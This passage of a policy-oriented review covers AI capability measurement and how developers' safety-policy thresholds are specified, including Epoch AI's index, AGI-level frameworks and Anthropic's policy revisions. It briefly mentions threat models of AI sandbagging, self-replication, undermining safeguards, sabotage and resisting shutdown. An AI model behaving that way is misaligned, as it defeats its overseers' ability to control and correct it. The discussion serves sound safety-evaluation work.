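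The index applies the formula above to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, so each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The fitting procedure estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

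Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that these numbers have no meaning in isolation and that a model's score can shift when new models and results enter the data, even if nobody retests that model. A policy that set its threshold at 160 would need to freeze the data or specify how to convert the number after each update.

The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. There are now 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho and colleagues thought their set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They also acknowledged that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves essentially doubles its weight, as splitting an environment did in the example with systems A and B. A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image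 benchmark. A highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still receive a low score.

The index looks fairly robust as a broad ranking. *Messier* (2026) built a ranking from a different collection of benchmarks, and it correlated with Epoch AI's at 0.84 across 74 models. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which models deserve closer testing, but not to whether a model has a particular dangerous ability.

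### Generality without a population

According to *Binet's Error*, an essay on the history of intelligence testing, the field began with the question of what makes one item harder than another and then turned to how abilities correlate. Hernández-Orallo went back to difficulty. The starting point is a curve that plots an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h. Capability is the area under this curve, Ψ. Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a single step, with success on everything up to some difficulty and failure beyond it. Hernández-Orallo measures the departure from a step as the spread:

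S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the area under h × ψ(h)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, a system that solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5, a spread of 0 and therefore infinite generality. A system that solves half the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. The calculation doesn't depend on other systems' results, provided the difficulty measure comes from the tasks themselves.

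In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, animals and machines, using a version of generality that runs from −1 to 1. When 496 people solved 23 mazes, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were highly general. Generality averaged 0.31 and was almost uncorrelated with capability. On letter-series puzzles, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the 48 humans, because they solved some hard series and missed easy ones with other patterns. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 odours showed low generality. Their success didn't drop sharply at some limit, as it would if their memory had a fixed capacity.

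In an image-recognition task, by contrast, capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92 across humans, macaques and six neural networks. The researchers cautioned that a narrow range of difficulties might explain this. So the two measures can diverge, but how much depends on the tasks.

Capability scores also depend on how one measures difficulty. For 419 programs that classified iris flowers, the researchers tried two measures of how hard each flower was to classify. A neural network had the highest capability under one measure, and a much simpler statistical method did under the other. Stretching the difficulty scale also changes the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty. This approach removes the dependence on a population, which helps a developer with a single new model, but the success rate at each difficulty level is still an average over whatever tasks the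 testers chose.

### Scales of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 18 scales of difficulty in a system called ADeLe. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 test items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

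A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is greater. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of those items correctly. If testers repeated the hardest items 500 times in the test, its average score would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

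The researchers used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 models would succeed on individual items. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score alone would give 0.5, because every item would get the same chance of success.

ADeLe's approach is probably the most promising of these methods for safety testing, because a threshold is a claim about tasks nobody has tried. An expert could rate the steps of a feared attack and compare them with a model's profile. But the first version of ADeLe contained only text, with few items that require a model to act over many steps and few hard enough for the best models of early 2025. The ADeLe Team has called for new versions because models have advanced quickly. The scales are also broad.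 A single scale for natural science covers both virology and astronomy, so a model could be average on that scale but excellent at virology.

### How much of a score is luck

Any test uses only a sample of the possible tasks. With 100 independent tasks, a model that would succeed on 60% of all such tasks will usually score between about 50% and 70%. Generalizability theory extends this reasoning to other sources of error, such as the choice of harness. Researchers estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, then calculate how reliable a different test design would be.

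Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express the reliability of a ranking of models as

V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × harness)/m + V(residual)/(nm))

where each V is a variance, n is the number of tasks and m the number of harnesses. The term for model × task measures how far some tasks favour some models, and the next term does the same for harnesses. To take invented values, let the four variances be 1, 2, 0.5 and 3. A test with 50 tasks and one harness has a reliability of 0.63. Doubling the tasks raises it only to 0.65, but using two harnesses on the original 50 tasks raises it to 0.76. With one harness, even an unlimited number of tasks could not raise it above 0.67.

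Real tests show the same pattern. Using results from 22 benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular harness, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised these by at most about 0.10. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.25 across several safety benchmarks, but with only five models, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88.

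A threshold requires reliable absolute scores as well as a reliable ranking. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, reports separate reliability figures for relative standing and for absolute scores. A better harness that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged but may put several models above the pass mark.

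This method works well for deciding what to test more in dangerous-capability evaluations. But it treats tasks and harnesses as random draws from a larger collection and estimates an average across them. Someone who has stolen a model's weights will look for the harness that works best, and an attacker will look for the weakest target. For these threats, testers need to estimate the best result a determined person could obtain, which may be far above the average.

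### Setting the pass mark

None of these tools determines how high a score is too high. Examination boards face a similar question when they set a cut score, the lowest passing mark. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. Each expert estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly, then adds up the estimates. For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 for five questions give a cut score of 3 out of 5. The board averages the experts' totals, often after the experts have discussed their differences.

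In the bookmark method, the board arranges the questions from easiest to hardest, using item response theory. Each expert places a bookmark after the last question that the borderline candidate would probably get right, where "probably" often means a two-in-three chance. The formula converts the bookmark into an ability, which is the cut score. If the last question before the bookmark has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, the cut score is 1.69. If "probably" meant an 80% chance, the same bookmark would give a cut score of 2.39.

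Both methods rely on judgement, but they make it visible. A developer using either would have to describe the borderline case, record each expert's estimate and show how much the experts disagreed. This would be better than setting a pass mark without publishing the reasoning.

Examiners have usually taught or worked with borderline candidates, but nobody has comparable experience of a model that is only just dangerous. Exam boards can also check a pass mark by seeing whether people who narrowly passed went on to do the job well, whereas developers can't wait for a catastrophe to check their thresholds. It may be easier to ask the panel about the person using the model, specifically which steps would defeat an attacker with a given level of skill and how good the model's help would have to be to get that attacker past each one.

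The bookmark method also assumes that a test-taker who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easier ones, but jagged models often can't. A total score lets success on some questions make up for failure on others, which may not suit a project in which every step has to work. Driving tests avoid this by requiring a pass in both theory and practice. A capability test could set a separate pass mark for each essential step, but it would have to allow for steps that the attacker can do without the model.

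## Frameworks that grade AI systems by level of generality

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. A safety policy would be much simpler if its threshold depended only on how close a system is to AGI, because a developer could grade the system once and know which safeguards it needed. Since 2023, researchers have published several frameworks for grading systems by how close they are to AGI. The frameworks differ in which tasks they count, which people they compare the system with, and whether they combine the results into one score.

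### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* in 2023. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), they wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They drew several principles from nine earlier definitions and case studies, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises. A system qualifies as AGI based on what it can do, regardless of how, so consciousness is irrelevant. It doesn't have to be deployed, since a developer might hold back a capable system for legal or safety reasons. The test tasks should be ones people value for economic, social, artistic or similar reasons.

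*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains that the framework is a grid with two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with humans, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
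|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
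| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being tested. Testers would compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the first level of general systems and no system at the higher levels. The version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) still marked Virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved.

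To count as Competent AGI, a system has to reach the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The rating therefore doesn't show a system's best abilities, which may be the dangerous ones. A system that outperformed every human at finding software flaws, but fell short of the median on most other tasks, would still be rated only Emerging. Morris and colleagues didn't fix a list of tasks or give each a weight, so whoever builds the test decides what "most" covers. They prefer tasks that people value, which is sensible for measuring usefulness but could leave out dangerous tasks, such as the steps involved in making a pathogen.

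According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to classifying AI systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. These levels would separate a system that can do a dozen kinds of work from one that can do hundreds, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one kind of work.

*Levels of AGI* also has a separate scale for autonomy. Its six levels are no AI, AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert (the AI leads the work and a human guides it) and fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people still choose how much autonomy to allow. If an engineer asks a model for advice and makes the changes herself, the model is a consultant, even if it could run the whole network alone. Morris and colleagues linked different risks to different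 levels, such as excessive trust in a consultant and misaligned goals in an agent. The scale is useful for safety because risk depends on autonomy as well as ability. But someone who steals a model can choose a different level than its developer intended.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, specified the tasks that *Levels of AGI* had left open. They defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a score, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities built from decades of factor analysis. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total, and called 100% AGI. The scores they published in October 2025 are now history, since OpenAI has replaced both models:

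| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

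GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities, so no choice of weights could rank GPT-4 above it. But GPT-5's overall score of 57% depends heavily on the weights. It would be 100% if only mathematics counted and zero if only long-term memory storage counted. Hendrycks and colleagues said they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

A system could score 70% by getting full marks on seven of the ten abilities and zero on the other three, and it could do this in 120 different ways. One such system might lack vision, hearing and speed. It could still give a would-be attacker detailed written advice about a weapon, because the attacker can wait for the answer. But it would be a poor choice for impersonating someone's colleague in a live phone call, since it can't hear or respond quickly. Another system might lack general knowledge,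 reasoning, and reading and writing, which would make it nearly useless as an adviser. Real abilities overlap too much for such tidy profiles, but a policy with a threshold at 80% would exempt both systems, and one with a threshold at 60% would cover both equally.

The weights within each ability also matter. Science, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, makes up 2% of the total. GPT-4 already had the full 2%, so a later model could reach expert level in virology without gaining any points for it. Programming isn't among the listed abilities, so a model that learned to break into computer networks would gain nothing directly, though learning to reproduce a musical rhythm could add 1%.

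These gaps are reasonable because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what well-educated people can commonly do, so they deliberately left out specialised economic know-how and physical skills. They also warned that the total score could mislead. A system could score 90% while being unable to store new memories, so they recommended reporting the whole profile. Their framework describes tasks and gives examples but has no automatic test, so graders can arrive at different scores.

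*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) compares several definitions of AGI and finds that this one specifies its comparison group precisely but doesn't state whether performance in response to prompts is enough. This omission matters for safety because answering an attacker's questions one at a time is a different ability from carrying out the attack alone.

### A profile without a total

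Google DeepMind's second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties rather than giving a single total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The framework uses human performance as its standard, whereas the earlier formula by co-author Shane Legg and Hutter covered every computable environment.

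Testers first give the system many tasks for each of ten faculties, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

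The profile reports attention and reasoning separately, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. Testers still have to combine results from many tasks into one score for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues suggested using either a simple aggregate or item response theory, but left the choice open. They published profiles only for hypothetical systems because existing tests were inadequate, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In a launch post also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to build tests.

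The comparison group can considerably change a system's apparent level. Suppose 1% of the people in a general sample have trained in some skill, and all of them outperform everyone else at it. *Levels of AGI* would rate a system that matches the median trained person as Competent, but that system outperforms 99.5% of the sample. If the skill is even rarer and only one person in 10,000 has the training, the top 1% contains 99 untrained people for every trained one, so a system could reach the 99th percentile without coming close to an expert. Comparing a system with a general sample is a reasonable way to find out whether it lacks ordinary human abilities, but a poor way to tell whether it can replace a specialist whom an attacker would otherwise need.

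Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because the model alone may behave differently from the product people use. They acknowledge that a model appears more intelligent when it has a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For instance, a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

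The framework leaves out propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks, and treats speed as a separate measurement. Burnell and colleagues also say that cognitive tests can't replace tests in the setting where people will use the system. They don't yet know how much a weakness in one faculty affects real tasks. People writing a safety policy would need that evidence before they could treat a low score on planning, for example, as reassuring.

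### The AGI clause and the "AGI era"

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. For several years, a great deal of money therefore depended on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition was too vague for a contract because it doesn't specify which work counts, which humans to compare with or who decides.

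The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold was measurable but had little to do with generality. As Hendrycks and colleagues observed, a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

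In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. The panel was a sensible safeguard because OpenAI could gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. A developer judging whether its own model has crossed a safety threshold usually has no partner with a contractual right to object.

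The panel was never needed. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported that reading in September. He said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

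Brockman closed a briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, according to Horne (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

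Astra's ability to work directly in browsers, spreadsheets and desktop software partly supported Brockman's claim. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compared the claim with the charter's definition, which would require evidence about most economically valuable work. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch did not include one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. No regulator had to check the claim. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the US review before release was voluntary and that Europe had no such check.

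By then the label no longer had contractual force, so Brockman could use it loosely with little consequence. But OpenAI's narrower judgement about Astra's hacking ability led the company to slow the release for more safety testing and limit the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

### Usefulness, human likeness and harm

Levels do have advantages for safety. A shared scale lets researchers and officials compare systems from different developers, and a detailed profile of a system's abilities can give early warning that several risks are about to change together. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that long prompts are a poor substitute for long-term memory in tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A system that gained such memory might become better at managing a laboratory project, a fraud and a network intrusion. Developers would then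 have reason to repeat their dangerous-capability tests, even if no earlier result had given cause for concern.

Broad testing also helps with harms that nobody has anticipated. A list of threat models contains only the dangers its writers thought of, whereas a wide range of tests might reveal an unexpected strength. But the tests have to be hard enough to measure that strength. The science questions on which GPT-4 had already scored full marks could not show any further improvement, and a human percentile can't distinguish two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample.

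The main difficulty is that these scales don't measure harm. OpenAI's charter and *Levels of AGI* give weight to work that people find valuable, while the two later frameworks compare systems with the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised this and defined "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, as systems that could arrive before or after it. If a system can help cause a pandemic before it reaches AGI, safeguards that begin at AGI will come too late.

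The objection has less force when a harm requires many abilities at once. A system that tried to operate indefinitely without human help would have to plan, remember, obtain resources and deal with people who wanted to stop it. A broad ability profile is more informative about that danger than about the danger of expert advice on one pathogen, although it doesn't measure whether the system would try. A low generality level is still not a good reason to skip the tests for particular harms.

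## What the thresholds in AI developers' safety policies specify

The thresholds set by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all tie safeguards to particular dangers rather than to a general level of intelligence, which avoids the main weakness of the AGI frameworks. But to specify an environment fully, a developer also has to decide who is using the model, what resources they have and what defences they face, and the published thresholds often leave these choices open.

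### Seven parts of a threshold

A threshold gives testers most of what they need to know if it specifies the actor, the outcome, the target or setting, the tools and budget, the human help allowed, the reliability and the baseline. For example, a developer could write that a model crosses the threshold if a criminal with no hacking experience could use it to steal patient records from a hospital that installs updates promptly. The criminal could spend at most $5,000, could not get help from an expert, and would have to succeed in at least one attempt out of ten. The same person would also have to fail almost every time with only a search engine. Changing any of these seven details can change which models cross the threshold. If the hospital rarely installed updates, for instance, a much weaker model would cross it.

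The table below divides five developers' criteria for known chemical and biological weapons in the same way. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That version took effect on 8 July, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated it as current in November. OpenAI's wording comes from the "high" level in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table uses wording from 2025, the year covered by the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. "Empty" means that the threshold's wording leaves the matter open.

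| Part | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Meta, 2025 | xAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources | Actors with low or moderate skill | Empty |
| Outcome | Making or obtaining, and then using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Spread of known weapons with medium impact | An answer to a restricted question |
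| Target or setting | Empty | Empty | "Reference scenarios", not described | Empty | A set of restricted questions |
| Tools and budget | Empty | Empty | Low to medium resources, no figure | Empty | Empty |
| Human help allowed | Individuals or groups, no size given | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Reliability | Empty | Empty | Part of "expected harm", no figure | Empty | Fewer than 1 answer in 20 |
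| Baseline | Empty | Tools available in 2021 | Empty | What the actor could do without the model | Empty |

All three developers with 2025 wording have since revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a more rigorous replacement for its original framework the same month, and xAI issued a new text on 30 June. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also preparing a new version, but OpenAI was still applying its existing thresholds to its Astra model on 1 September.

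Developers specify the actor and the outcome most often. Only Google DeepMind mentions the attacker's resources and only Anthropic mentions how many people might be involved, and neither gives a figure. Most of the five also leave out reliability. Anthropic's threshold requires the model to help "significantly" and OpenAI's requires "meaningful" assistance, but neither gives a success rate. Even if a model's help works only one time in 20, someone who can make 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. Twenty attempts may be feasible for an attack on software but not for a weapons project in which each attempt takes months, so it's hard to choose a sensible success rate without also knowing the attacker's resources.

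xAI did give a number, but it measures something else. Its framework of August 2025 accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. Training the model to refuse more often would lower that rate without removing any of its knowledge, so the figure is a test of safeguards. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, also promised quantitative thresholds.

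Developers have decent reasons to leave some parts of a threshold open. A threshold as detailed as the hospital example wouldn't cover a criminal who attacked a school, and a developer may not want to publish a precise description of the attack it fears most. But someone has to fill every gap before testing, because a test needs a setting, a budget and a definition of success. If three parts are open and each has two sensible readings, the same sentence can describe eight different thresholds. A developer that chooses among them after building its model can choose one that the model doesn't cross.

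Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons is more specific. It concerns a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there are hundreds, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic gives no success rate or time limit, but a tester would know roughly whom to recruit for a trial.

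### Domains instead of general intelligence

The broader lists of thresholds are also organized by domain. Besides its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic has one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's 2025 version covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the latest version merged the last two. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. xAI's December 2025 text had two categories, malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) notes that risk domains may overlap and allows for others that matter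 for a particular model.

Some thresholds come closer to general ability. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how fast the "aggregate capabilities" of AI are improving, so a broad measure such as Epoch AI's index could serve as evidence. But Anthropic uses this measure to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, and no particular score counts as dangerous. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy, another fairly general ability, as a research topic. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company was still working on threat models and tests for long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication and attempts by a model to undermine safeguards.

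Of the twelve policies that METR compared, the AGI Readiness Policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models, came closest in name to setting a threshold for general ability. But it used general ability only as a trigger for more specific tests. A high enough score on a coding benchmark would require Magic to begin testing for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. That seems a reasonable use of a broad score, because a false alarm would only lead to some extra testing.

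A developer that sets thresholds by domain still has to decide which domains to include, and two of OpenAI's documents differ on whether to include manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now deals with it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control.

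Within each domain, the developers specify the environment mostly through short phrases about people, targets and access. "Basic technical backgrounds" describes the people, OpenAI's cyber thresholds refer to "hardened" targets, and Anthropic's misalignment threshold requires "extensive access to sensitive assets". Each of these phrases can exclude most of the environments in which a model might work. For example, even a high score on unprotected practice servers is little evidence that a model meets a threshold for hardened targets.

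### The model and its surroundings

The wording is also inconsistent about whether a threshold applies to the model alone or to the model together with its tools, users and permissions. In OpenAI's cybersecurity category, one route to the "critical" level concerns a "tool-augmented model", while the "high" level mentions only "the model". OpenAI probably means tools to count at both levels, since few cyber operations are possible without them, but a tester could reasonably conclude that the high level allows no extra tools. When OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the critical level, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described what the model could do "with the right tools and access", which explicitly includes more than the model alone.

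Google DeepMind's 2025 thresholds for machine-learning research differed in a similar way. A model reached one level if it could fully automate the work of a research team, and another if Google DeepMind had already used it to speed up AI progress substantially. An unused model could reach only the first level. It is worth tracking both what might happen next and what has already happened, but evidence about one can't replace evidence about the other.

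Anthropic is more open about the difference and calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds. Its misalignment threshold covers systems that have a moderate ability to act alone and deceive, and that an organisation relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets. The same model could therefore be below the threshold while it answers customers' questions and above it once Anthropic lets it help train its successor. This definition is sensible because a model with no access to anything important can do little sabotage. But a test before release can't permanently establish that a model is below the threshold, because the model can cross it without any change in its weights if managers later give it more access.

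This creates a practical problem for developers whose thresholds mention only the model, because customers connect models to new tools after release and a better harness can appear months after the last test. Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has used "tracked capability levels" in certain domains as an intermediate step, in addition to its critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists them among the main improvements in that version. The extra levels help with this problem only if someone repeats the tests when a model's tools or harness change.

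### How Anthropic redesigned its thresholds

Anthropic's policy has the longest published record of changes, and the changelog in version 3.4 gives reasons for most of them. Before the first large revision, in October 2024, early signs of self-replication were enough to require the third level of safeguards. Anthropic then turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get more tests, and Anthropic would prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the safeguards would no longer take effect automatically.

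Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats. It had since decided that replication at that level didn't justify the stronger safeguards. This correction is plausible, because a model that can copy itself to a practice server has some useful skills but may still be unable to pay for computing power or survive attempts to shut it down. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research because rapid progress in that area could outpace the company's ability to assess other risks.

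The second change replaced tests chosen in advance with a reasoned argument that a model was well short of a threshold. Anthropic thought fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Anthropic removed several numbers along with the fixed tests. It replaced the rule that elicitation should use 1% of a model's training compute with a requirement that testers match the effort a likely attacker would make. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, on the grounds that nobody could yet predict how large the buffer should be. The new elicitation rule reflects the actual danger more closely, since an attacker has no reason to stop at 1%. But checking whether testers have followed it requires judging how much effort an attacker would make, as well as measuring compute.

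In the review it published with this revision, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the testers hadn't designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right. Still, it could list the missed deadline and the missing buffer as breaches only because the earlier policy had specified both. Under the newer policy, a missing buffer is one weakness in a longer argument rather than a breach.

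In 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It had found that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This fits the uneven abilities of real models. A model might need stronger protection against one kind of weapons misuse long before it can automate research.

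By February 2026, Anthropic was also having trouble with the argued case. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI-research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already partly avoided this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.5, by promising to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic could decide whether a report was due by comparing the new model with Opus 4.5, without settling whether it had crossed the threshold.

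Version 3.0, published later that month, removed the fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels, which Anthropic had come to see as "overly rigid". For each threshold, the policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue, such as that using or stealing the model won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can support that argument with whatever protections work best. Anthropic still uses its numbered safety levels for the protections it already has in place.

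The same version separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It therefore promises to delay a model that crosses the AI-research threshold only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, though it may also pause in others. Anthropic's response to a model that crosses this threshold now depends partly on the state of the competition, which tests of the model cannot measure.

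### Judgement in place of red lines

Anthropic had once promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast" with that commitment. Their worry is understandable, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong interest in finding the argument for its safety convincing, and a red line is most useful when the company would prefer to cross it.

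Red lines had faults, though. The replication threshold would have required expensive safeguards for an ability that Anthropic no longer considered dangerous enough to need them, and a fixed test could also have let a dangerous model through. The main weakness of Anthropic's new approach, which the company acknowledges, is that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

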